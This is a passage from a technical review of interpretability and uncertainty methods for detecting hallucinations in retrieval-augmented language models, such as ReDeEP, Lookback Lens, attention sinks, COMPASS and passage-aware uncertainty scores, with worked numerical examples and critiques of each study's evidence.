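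A direct test of the late layers would intervene on them while the passage and memory disagree. Two of the studies above come close. Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's hidden states into word scores (the logit lens) and found that the passage's answer and the remembered one separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This measurement shows where the preference becomes readable, but not which answer the late layers favour. Li and colleagues intervened by switching off whole layers of Gemma-2b one at a time. When the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph, switching off nearly any layer made the remembered answer more likely, so the late layers in that small model on balance favoured the passage's answer.

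## What is different inside the model when an answer departs from its source

A model sometimes makes claims that the passage in its prompt does not support, even when the passage is correct. To find out what goes wrong, researchers sort many answers written from a passage into faithful and hallucinated ones and compare the model's attention and hidden states in the two groups. Unless noted otherwise, a hallucinated answer here is one with an unsupported claim.

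### The RAGTruth corpus

Many of these comparisons rely on RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers that Niu and colleagues released in 2024. The tasks are answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and writing text from structured data. *LUMINA* (2025), which presents another hallucination detector, lists 15,090 answers for training detectors and 2,700 for testing them. The answers come from three sizes of Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human annotators marked the hallucinated words, and each answer has an overall label. Researchers still test detectors on RAGTruth, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), although the models that produced its answers are now old.

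Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed comparison on RAGTruth in *ReDeEP*, and also had three annotators label answers from Llama-3-8B. Their recall figures (the share of hallucinated answers that a detector caught) suggest how often these models hallucinated. Many of the figures are consistent with 226 hallucinated answers for Llama-2-7B, 207 for Llama-2-13B and 243 for Llama-3-8B, which would be 50%, 46% and 54% of the 450 test answers per model. These rates are high partly because a single unsupported phrase makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

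### One score for the passage and one for memory

Sun and colleagues devised one score for how attention heads use the passage and another for the parametric knowledge that feed-forward layers add.

The external context score asks whether the word the model is writing resembles the part of the passage that a head attends to. For one head and one token of the answer, they take the 10% of passage tokens with the largest attention weights and average their hidden states at the last layer, which gives a vector e. They compare e with the answer token's own last-layer state x, using cosine similarity:

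external context score = (e · x) / (length of e × length of x)

Suppose the Dublin passage has 20 tokens, so the top 10% is two tokens. In this invented example, hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands, and the two tokens have the states (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4). If the state for "Dublin" in the answer is (4, 3), its score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the model then writes "1971", which is not in the passage, with the state (5, 0), the score for that token is 15 / 25 = 0.60. The score of a whole answer is the average over its tokens, here 0.78.

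The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden state just before the layer into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, using the logit lens from the previous section, and do the same with the state just after it. If p is the distribution before, q the distribution after, and m the average of the two, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

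parametric knowledge score = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Suppose "Dublin" and "Cork" are the only possible words. Each has a probability of 0.5 before the layer. After it, "Dublin" has 0.9 and "Cork" has 0.1, so their average probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The two sums are 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087 and 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116, and the score is half their total, 0.10. A layer that only raised "Dublin" from 0.5 to 0.6 would score 0.005.

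This score counts any change in the prediction as parametric knowledge, wherever the change came from. A layer that shifts the prediction to "Dublin" because earlier heads brought the word in from the passage gets the same 0.10 as a layer that shifts it to "Cork" because of a false memory. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not be exact and call them "intuitive proxies".

### Faithful and hallucinated answers in Llama-2-7B-chat

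Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat had a higher average external context score for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. They conclude that the model uses the passage less when it hallucinates.

However, the results for the 1,006 heads are far from independent. All heads share the same last-layer hidden states and differ only in which tenth of the passage they select, so if hallucinated answers resemble the passage less overall, almost every head will show that difference. The labelling also contributes some of the difference, because annotators marked answers as hallucinated when their content departed from the passage.

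A copying head is an attention head that, when it attends to a word such as "Dublin", makes "Dublin" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to recognise such heads from their weights, without running the model. The retrieval heads in the previous section are similar, but researchers identify them by observing what they do with a prompt. Sun and colleagues used an approximation of Elhage and colleagues' method that needs less computation. The more a head's weights promoted copying, the larger the gap in its score between faithful and hallucinated answers tended to be, with a moderate correlation of 0.41.

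In the feed-forward layers, by contrast, parametric knowledge scores were higher for hallucinated answers, mainly in the later layers. Sun and colleagues call the later layers whose scores correlate most strongly with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs" (feed-forward networks) and conclude that these layers add too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream.

One of their own checks makes that reading less certain. On questions that Llama-2 could also answer correctly closed-book, its late layers had lower parametric knowledge scores than on hallucinated answers. They take this as support, citing Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that models rely less on memory when a passage is present. But if the score measured recall, one might expect it to be high when the model can answer from memory. Perhaps it measures how much the prediction is still changing in the late layers. When passage and memory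 agree, the early layers may already produce the final prediction, so the later layers change it little.

### Attended to, then lost

A low external context score can occur because the head selects the wrong part of the passage, or because it selects the right part and the model still writes something else. To find out which is more common, Sun and colleagues took cases in which Llama-2-7B-chat had hallucinated and split each source document into spans. For each hallucinated stretch of an answer, they found the span that got the most attention while the model was writing it. They then asked GPT-4o whether that span contained the information needed to spot the conflict.

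The model attended to the right part of the source in 77.5% of these errors and to the wrong part in the other 22.5%. In the running example, the usual failure would be to write "Cork" while attending mainly to the sentence that names Dublin. The information is more often lost during generation than never attended to, so a detector that only checked whether the model attended to the right sentence would miss most of these errors. The result also fits Basu and colleagues' observation that attention heads go on attending to the answer in a passage even when the model answers from memory.

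The test does not show where the information gets lost. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress what the copying heads bring in, but they did not test this. They also give no comparable figure for faithful answers. If the top span were the right one in 95% of those, misplaced attention would still be a considerable part of the problem. If it were right in 77%, attention would not explain any of the difference between faithful and unfaithful answers. A span can also hold several facts, so a model could attend to the right span but the wrong fact within it.

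### Noise, amplification and the AARF correction

The evidence so far is correlational. Sun and colleagues then ran two interventions on Llama-2-7B-chat. In the first, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers, so that the heads attended to arbitrary tokens. In the second, they multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers most associated with hallucination. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers.

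They measured the effect on answers known to be faithful, using the negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns a text a lower probability. Halving the probability of a token adds 0.69 to it. Both interventions raised this value significantly more than their controls did, so these components matter more than their neighbours for producing faithful answers.

Sun and colleagues also describe the relationship with hallucination as causal, which their experiment does not quite establish. When a faithful answer becomes less probable, a hallucination could become more probable, but so could a differently worded faithful answer, or gibberish. Multiplying a layer's output by ten also pushes the model well outside its normal operation. This shows that a huge excess does damage, but the excess they observed in hallucinated answers was minute (they had to scale up the differences between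 layers by ten million to plot them).

Their correction method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), is a more direct test because the model writes new answers while the method is applied. AARF computes a hallucination score for each token from the two scores above. If that score exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the selected feed-forward layers by a number below 1. These multipliers were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly (AC), a second dataset of answers from accurate passages.

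Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers produced with and without AARF. GPT-4o more often judged the AARF answers more truthful, and they conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". The comparison was not blind, because the prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline". It also included the advice that ties were generally unnecessary. Because GPT-4o judged which answer was more truthful, the result is a count of wins, not a hallucination rate. AARF strengthens attention and weakens feed-forward layers together, so the win count cannot show which of the two changes helped.

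### How well the two scores detect hallucinations

The detector itself, ReDeEP, is a weighted sum. It adds up the parametric knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts the external context scores of selected copying heads. There are two versions. The token version works as described above. The chunk version cuts the passage and the answer into longer pieces, uses attention to pair each piece of the answer with a piece of the passage, and has a separate embedding model compare the two texts. These are the AUROCs on RAGTruth:

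| Model | Version | External context score only | Parametric knowledge score only | Both | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Token | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chunk | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | Token | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chunk | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | Token | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chunk | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

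Both scores carry some information, but most of it comes from the comparison with the passage. In the token version, adding the parametric knowledge score raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The lead over other methods is also small. For Llama-2-7B, the best competing method was RAGAS, which doesn't use the model's internals and instead has another language model (here GPT-4o-mini) split the answer into statements and check each against the passage. On Dolly (AC), the chunk version had a larger lead, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.84 and 0.74 for the three models.

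For four competing methods based on sampling or uncertainty, Sun and colleagues report results for the two Llama-2 models that are identical to the fourth decimal, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The settings also varied widely between models. For the token version on RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues selected one copying head and 10 feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B. This does not fit well with the idea that a few late layers are responsible. Tuning on a validation set is normal for a detector, but it makes the detector's success weak evidence for the mechanism that inspired it.

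### A smaller model and retrieved graphs

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed the same two scores in Qwen3-0.6b, a model from another family, which answered questions about the financial reports of large US companies. An existing detector marked the unsupported spans, and the study kept the 1,852 answers where at least one of two language models agreed with the detector's label.

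Tan and colleagues found both main correlations again, but ran no interventions. External context scores were higher for faithful answers in every head, and parametric knowledge scores were higher for hallucinated answers in nearly every layer, especially the later ones. They did not find the link with copying heads again, so they gave their classifier the scores from all heads rather than selecting heads beforehand.

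The detector caught 90% of the hallucinated answers (recall), but only 64% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.75. GPT-5 scored 0.84 just by reading the passage and the answer.

In the most revealing test, Tan and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6b the passages along with answers written by a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, and computed the scores from Qwen's attention and hidden states. F1 was again 0.75, close to the 0.77 of GPT-5. But Qwen's internals contain no trace of what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini when it wrote those answers, so the scores must largely reflect how well the text of an answer matches the passage. That is useful in a detector, and this one needs little compute, but it weakens the case that the scores reveal how a hallucination arises.

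*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph instead of passages of text. The graph stores facts as triples, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and the system pastes up to a few dozen of them into the prompt. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 5,000 questions about films that each needed one step through the graph. An answer counted as hallucinated if it overlapped too little with the answer key.

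They used one measure for attention and one for hidden states. The path reliance degree is the share of attention on the triples that connect the question to its answer, minus the share on everything else. The semantic alignment score is the cosine similarity between the hidden state of an answer token and the most similar of the relevant triples, so it resembles the external context score. Splitting the answers at the median of each measure gave four groups with these hallucination rates:

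| | Low semantic alignment | High semantic alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Less attention on the connecting triples** | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| **More attention on the connecting triples** | 10.9% | 9.5% |

Alignment matters more than attention here, as in ReDeEP. Hallucinated answers had clearly lower alignment (a difference of 0.60 standard deviations) and only slightly more attention on the connecting triples (0.18). Li and colleagues interpret that extra attention as over-reliance on a shortcut. For single-step questions, though, the connecting triples are the facts that answer the question, so it is odd to treat attention to them as a fault. Among poorly aligned answers, those with more attention on these triples were hallucinated half as often as those with less.

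In an ablation, the detector had an AUROC of 0.66 for Llama-2-7B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B when it used only the two internal measures. Adding surface features of the answer, such as its length, repetitions and number of commas, raised these to 0.83 and 0.85. Slightly more than half of the full detector's advantage over chance therefore came with features that anyone could compute without access to the model, so its score doesn't show how well the internal measures work by themselves. This study, too, did not intervene on the model.

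### The lookback ratio

A simpler signal uses attention weights alone. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, reasoned that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends mainly to what it has just written instead of the source. For each head and each new token, they compute

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

where C is the average attention weight on a token of the source and N the average weight on a token of the model's own output so far. Suppose the source has 100 tokens, the model has written 4, and a head gives 60% of its attention to the source. Then C = 0.6 / 100 = 0.006 and N = 0.4 / 4 = 0.1, and the ratio is 0.006 / 0.106 = 0.06.

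Because C and N are averages, the ratio depends on length. If the head keeps the same 60:40 split after 40 tokens of output, N falls to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 0.38. The first token of an answer has no output before it. *LEMON* (2026), a recent detector that still uses these features, sets N to zero in that case, which makes the ratio 1 for any head that attends to the prompt. A ratio means little on its own, so it is safest to compare answers at similar positions.

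Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from documents that contained the right facts. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated spans, and it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries. It found no errors in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. Chuang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 attention heads.

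When given the start and end of each span, the lookback classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions and, without retraining, 0.85 on summaries. A classifier that used the full hidden states of layer 28 did about as well, with 0.91 and 0.84. In practice, nobody knows in advance where the suspicious span is. With fixed windows of eight tokens, the lookback classifier reached 0.87 on questions but only 0.66 on summaries. The hidden-state classifier dropped further, from 0.97 on questions to 0.58 on summaries.

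They also used the classifier to steer the model's writing. The model drafted eight versions of the next eight tokens, the classifier selected the one it scored as most faithful, and the process repeated. On a different set of 1,000 news articles, the number of summaries with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414. A text-checking model trained on about 731,000 labelled examples gave a similar improvement. But the procedure selects among finished drafts without changing the model's attention, so it does not show that a lack of attention to the source causes hallucination.

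### Without a passage, the ratio has no source to measure

In closed-book answering, the formula still produces a number, but C now measures attention to words of the question, such as "Eavan Boland". The model needs to attend to her name to recall Dublin, but it would also do so if it were inventing Cork. The ratio therefore can no longer indicate whether the model relied on evidence or ignored it.

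The ratios may still help to predict errors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87 across four models for a lookback classifier trained on closed-book answers to TriviaQA. The paper counts any answer that does not match the key as a hallucination. The models answered without a source, so the classifier could not have been detecting neglect of one. A later section covers whether a detector trained with passages still works without them.

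### Attention sinks

Binkowski and colleagues propose a reason why attention predicts errors in both settings. In most language models, a few tokens receive a great deal of attention although they mean very little. These tokens, called attention sinks, are typically the marker that opens the text, a space or a punctuation mark. Attention heads seem to focus on them when there is no useful information to collect. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from the tokens after it. If three later tokens give the opening marker weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, its sink score is 0.7.

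The SinkProbe detector takes the largest sink scores from each attention head, ignores which tokens they belong to, and passes them to a linear classifier. In tests on four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, with seven sets of questions and mathematics problems, it was the best of seven attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations, though usually by a small margin. On Mistral-Nemo and Natural Questions, for example, SinkProbe scored 0.787 and the lookback classifier 0.782, a smaller difference than the variation of more than 0.02 between splits of the data.

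Sinks make the lookback ratio harder to interpret. The strongest sink is almost always in the prompt and is usually the opening marker. If the ratio counts that marker among the prompt tokens, a head that attends mostly to the marker will appear to be using the source. A sink in the model's own output lowers the ratio instead. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the lookback ratio mainly reflects sinks in the output, which are more closely associated with hallucination. (They print the ratio inverted, with N in the numerator, so a high value in their paper corresponds to a low one here.)

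This evidence is indirect for RAG because most of the tests gave the model no passage. The paper describes one dataset, SQuAD, as reading comprehension with a passage, but the models got 76% to 82% of its questions wrong, which looks more like answering from memory. Binkowski and colleagues say that sink scores only correlate with hallucinations, and that whether changing the sinks reduces hallucinations should be tested.

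### Attention patterns that differ from model to model

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, treat attention as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as links. They ask whether information can spread freely through the network or has to pass through a few links. One of their measures is the entropy of attention, which is high when a token's attention weights are spread widely. For example, equal weights on four tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

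The four tested models hallucinated in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more spread out in wrong answers than in right ones. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread hardly differed between right and wrong answers, but tokens in wrong answers attended more to themselves, especially in later layers. In all four models, the flow of information in the last layer was more obstructed in wrong answers. A linear classifier using these measures reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.85.

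These results are hard to reconcile with the work on sinks for Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups tested on Natural Questions. Binkowski and colleagues associate hallucination with attention that collapses onto a few tokens, while Jalilifard and colleagues associate it with attention that is too diffuse. Both could be true of different heads, since an average over all heads can hide a few that behave differently. Either way, a threshold tuned on one model's attention may flag the wrong answers in another.

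None of these questions came with a retrieved passage. The "context" in Jalilifard and colleagues' phrase "impaired context sharing" is the earlier tokens of the prompt and answer. They add that their measures can't distinguish a failure to pass on information from a gap in the model's knowledge, which is the more likely cause of many errors in closed-book answering. They did not intervene on attention either.

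### Raising attention to the passage

*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) intervenes on attention while the model is writing. It uses a variant of the lookback ratio, the share of a head's attention that goes to the passage. Attention to the question counts toward the total but not toward the passage's share, so attention to "Boland" in the question isn't mistaken for attention to the evidence. As the model writes, a classifier estimates the risk of hallucination from recent values of this share. When the risk is high, COMPASS adds a small amount b to the attention scores of the passage tokens in up to 16 heads in each layer of the upper half of the model. This multiplies their weights by e^b before the head rescales all its weights to add up to 1.

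Hallucination rates fell in every test, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. On RAGTruth, the fall was 4.2 points for Llama-2-7B, 5.8 for Llama-2-13B, 4.9 for Mistral-7B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The answers also shared more wording with the passage. Sahay and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label hallucinations, and its labels matched human judgement on 93 of 100 spans. Because the intervention changes only attention to the passage, it provides better evidence that this attention has some causal influence on hallucination than any of the correlations do.

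The influence looks modest. By the human labels in RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B hallucinates in about half of its answers. If the automatic labels give a similar rate, COMPASS prevents fewer than one hallucinated answer in ten. One reason may be that COMPASS increases attention to the passage only slightly. At full strength, the heads selected in a layer share a total b of 1, so with 16 heads the average is 1/16, which raises the weight on passage tokens by about 6%. Sun and colleagues point to another possible reason. If the model was already attending to the right part of the passage in three quarters of its failures, more attention would not help much, and an effective intervention would have to change what happens to the information afterwards. Repeating the experiment with a much larger increase in attention, and separately counting the errors where attention was already in the right place,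 would help distinguish these explanations.

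## Whether the model's uncertainty still signals error once text is retrieved

The scores in the previous section compare an answer with its source or track where the model's attention goes. A simpler approach ignores the source and uses the probability the model assigned to its own words. In closed-book answering, a model that hasn't learned where Boland was born should spread its probability over several cities, so an improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. A passage in the prompt complicates this because it can change the words' probability without making the answer any better supported.

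### Perplexity, predictive entropy and semantic entropy

Perplexity needs only one answer. If the answer has N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ]

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it gave the typical token a probability of one half.

Predictive entropy needs several answers. The model answers the same question B times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each answer r has a probability P(r), the product of its token probabilities:

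predictive entropy = −(1/B) × [ln P(r₁) + … + ln P(r_B)]

Suppose ten answers about Boland are "Dublin" five times, "In Dublin" twice, "Cork" twice and "Dublin, Ireland" once, and that the model's probabilities match these frequencies (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1). The predictive entropy is 1.22. Much of this is uncertainty about wording, since eight of the ten answers name the same city. Semantic entropy removes it by grouping answers that mean the same thing and adding up the probabilities in each group:

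semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

The groups here have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50.

Researchers use different formulas. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, take a plain average of −ln P over the groups, which would give 0.92 in this example. Others use "predictive entropy" to mean the spread of probability over the whole vocabulary at a single token. Values are therefore useful for comparing conditions within one study, but not for comparing results across papers.

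### A probable answer that the passage does not support

None of these formulas contains the passage except as part of the prompt. Suppose a model sees the passage on tides and answers "Dublin" from memory, giving its two tokens, "Dub" and "lin", probabilities of 0.90 and 0.98 (all the figures here are invented). The perplexity is

exp[ −½ × (ln 0.90 + ln 0.98) ] = 1.06

Now suppose the model sees the Dublin passage and answers "the Irish capital", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three words. The passage supports this answer, given the common knowledge that Dublin is Ireland's capital, but the answer's perplexity is 2.23 because the model could have phrased it in many other ways. A detector that flags high perplexity would flag this supported answer and pass the unsupported one.

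If the model had instead learned in training that Boland was born in Cork, it might also answer "Cork" with a perplexity of 1.06 when given the tide passage. The answer would then have low perplexity even though it is false and the passage doesn't support it. How big this problem is depends on how often models answer from memory when the passage lacks the answer, and how confident they are when they do.

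### Irrelevant passages also lower uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues gave Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B 3,000 questions from each of three datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). They sampled ten answers per question and tested seven uncertainty scores, with no passage, with passages from three search systems, and with passages chosen to be irrelevant or right. These are some of the average scores on PopQA:

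| Model and score | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Passages from a search (Contriever) | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Mistral-7B, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B, number of distinct meanings | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

The last row gives EigV, a score that roughly counts the different meanings among the ten answers. Mistral's answers agreed with one another as closely when the passage was irrelevant as when it was the right one. Soudani and colleagues conclude that the scores fall whenever a passage is provided and don't adequately reflect its relevance.

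Average uncertainty should fall when models are given the right passage, because they answer more questions correctly. But irrelevant passages also lowered uncertainty without improving accuracy, which is troubling. Refusals may explain part of this. If a model replies ten times that the passage doesn't contain the answer, its replies all mean the same thing and have a high probability, so its uncertainty scores are low. Yeh and Li found that newer models often abstain when given random documents. Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, so they would have counted a refusal as a confident error.

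Another of their results fits this explanation. Among the PopQA questions that Llama2-chat answered the same way with and without an irrelevant passage, predictive entropy rose slightly with the passage, from 0.897 to 0.909, and it rose more on the other two datasets. The fall in the overall PopQA average must therefore come from questions where the irrelevant passage changed the answer.

Irrelevant documents can lower a model's uncertainty when the prompt would otherwise contain no documents, but raise it when they dilute useful evidence. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in RAG systems, added ten random documents to ten that a search had retrieved. On two of three tasks, most systems became less accurate and less certain.

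### Five axioms for uncertainty under retrieval

Soudani and colleagues set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a passage. They assume that the passage is true and doesn't contradict itself, which rules out the Cork passage. The table applies the axioms to the running example. The last column gives the share of relevant PopQA questions on which the semantic entropy of Llama2-chat moved in the right direction, with passages from Contriever:

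| Axiom | Answer without a passage | Answer with a passage | Uncertainty should | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dublin | Dublin, and the passage names Dublin | Fall | 72% |
| 2 | Cork | Cork, though the passage names Dublin | Rise | 32% |
| 3 | Cork | Dublin, and the passage names Dublin | Fall | 94% |
| 4 | Dublin | Cork, though the passage names Dublin | Rise | 29% |
| 5 | Dublin | Dublin, and the passage is about tides | Stay about the same | Not tested with Contriever |

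The scores mostly satisfied axioms 1 and 3, which require uncertainty to fall, and mostly failed axioms 2 and 4, which require it to rise. No score passed axiom 5 on every dataset. One would expect this pattern if uncertainty simply tended to fall whenever a passage was present.

The groups of questions used to test axioms 2 and 4 are small, and the published percentages are consistent with sizes of 73 and 131. In the main test, Soudani and colleagues also used the answer key, not the passage itself, to infer whether the passage supported an answer. A wrong answer therefore counted as contradicted even if the search had returned nothing useful. They repeated the test with a classifier that compared the answer with the passage, and axioms 2 and 4 failed again.

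Their correction multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on the passage:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × uncertainty

α = k₁ × (agreement of the two answers) + k₂ × (support for the closed-book answer) + k₃ × (support for the RAG answer)

In the version that worked best, the two support values come from MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model. The constants k₁ to k₄ are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the answering model says "Dublin" both times and the passage fully supports it, α is 1 and the uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value. If it switches from a supported "Dublin" to an unsupported "Cork", α is 0.05 and the uncertainty rises by 15%.

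For Llama2-chat, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The AUROC of plain predictive entropy rose less, by 0.03 to 0.05. These AUROCs measure how well each score predicts wrong answers, not unsupported ones.

With k₃ at 0.90, nearly all of the correction comes from MiniCheck's assessment of the final answer. The gain shows that checking support helps, but it provides little evidence about the model's own uncertainty. The gain also does not depend on satisfying all the axioms. On PopQA, the AUROC rose by 0.09 even though the share of questions satisfying axiom 2 stayed at 32%.

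### Perplexity on planted errors and with a single passage

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, report a more favourable result that depends on a condition. They tested four models (Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) on two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD. Each model wrote faithful answers from retrieved passages and was also instructed to write answers with one unsupported detail, such as a different name, date or number. A judge model confirmed that the altered answers were unsupported.

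Ansari and Agrahari then matched the two kinds of answer by word count, since a detector could otherwise tell them apart by length. After matching, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. Perplexity gave 0.81 to 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. In each combination, the best of three methods that don't use uncertainty scored between 0.68 and 0.84.

These errors are artificial in a way that favours perplexity. The researchers instructed the model to change a detail, then measured how probable the altered answer was given only the question and the passages. The altered detail is likely to have a low probability because the model wouldn't normally have generated it. A natural hallucination is generated without such an instruction, so there is less reason to expect its probability to be low.

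For natural errors, Ansari and Agrahari gave the models only the top-ranked passage and labelled the answers that resulted. In two combinations, perplexity pointed the wrong way. It recovered with a second passage:

| Model and dataset | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | AUROC of perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 0.64–0.85 |
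| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 | 0.07–0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 | 0.74–0.91 |

Their explanation matches the tide passage example. When the passage lacks the decisive fact, the model fills it in from memory and assigns that answer a high probability, so its unsupported answers look less likely to be wrong than its supported ones. With a second passage, the evidence is present more often, and the model assigns a lower probability to answers that depart from it.

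The reversal rests on very little data. Qwen gave only seven supported answers on SQuAD with one passage, so all 651 pairs behind the AUROC of 0.200 involve the same seven answers. Both intervals lie below 0.5, but they overstate the certainty because the two combinations were picked after the results showed that perplexity failed there. The one-passage answers and the others also come from separate runs. Ansari and Agrahari repeated the one-passage test with five random samples and found that perplexity did worse where more answers were unsupported (a rank correlation of −0.81). They warn that testing a single retrieval depth can exaggerate or hide the failure.

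Part of the reversal could also come from how the answers were labelled. Some of the confident "unsupported" answers were abstentions that repeated names from the question. If the model says the passage doesn't mention where Eavan Boland was born, and the passage never mentions Boland, a strict judge may mark the reply as unsupported, though few readers would call it a hallucination. Ansari and Agrahari don't say how many of the 93 answers were of this kind.

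### Natural errors in RAGTruth

RAGTruth, the corpus from the previous section, contains real model errors labelled by people instead of a judge model. On 875 of its question-answering examples, Ansari and Agrahari found that perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, far below the result for planted errors. However, their four models scored answers that other models had written, so this perplexity measures how unpredictable the text was to the scoring models, not how uncertain the original models were when they generated it.

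Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, used models that had written RAGTruth answers. On questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64 in Mistral-7B, 0.48 in Llama-2-7B and 0.46 in Llama-2-13B. On news summaries, it was between 0.48 and 0.52 in all three. The highest entropy at any single token did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.67 on questions and 0.54 to 0.61 on summaries. Taking the maximum makes sense for long answers, because one invented date among a hundred correct words barely changes the average.

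Kuleshova and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the weak results. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When the researchers replaced the output of the five strongest induction heads with its average, correct answers became less probable and entropy rose, more than when they did the same to random heads. Copying from the passage therefore lowers entropy. But the same heads also activate entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward layer that flatten the distribution over all words without favouring any. Switching these neurons off lowered entropy. A correct answer copied from the passage can therefore have higher entropy than copying alone would give it.

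The induction heads still lowered entropy overall, so the neurons offset only part of that reduction. The experiments don't show how much of the overlap between faithful and hallucinated answers comes from this mechanism, and variation in wording is a simpler explanation for some of it. The INTRYGUE score multiplies entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, so it gives uncertainty less weight when the model appears to be copying. It reached 0.72 and 0.73 on questions for the two Llama-2 models, but only 0.60 on summaries. The lookback classifier from the previous section did about as well on the questions, with 0.71 and 0.76.

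### Predicting whether a passage will be useful

If uncertainty means something different with good and bad passages, one option is to score the passages. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict how useful a passage is to a particular language model. To create training data, they gave the language model one passage at a time and recorded whether its answer was correct (a, which is 0 or 1) and how strongly the passage implied the answer (e, between 0 and 1):

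utility = (a + e) / 2

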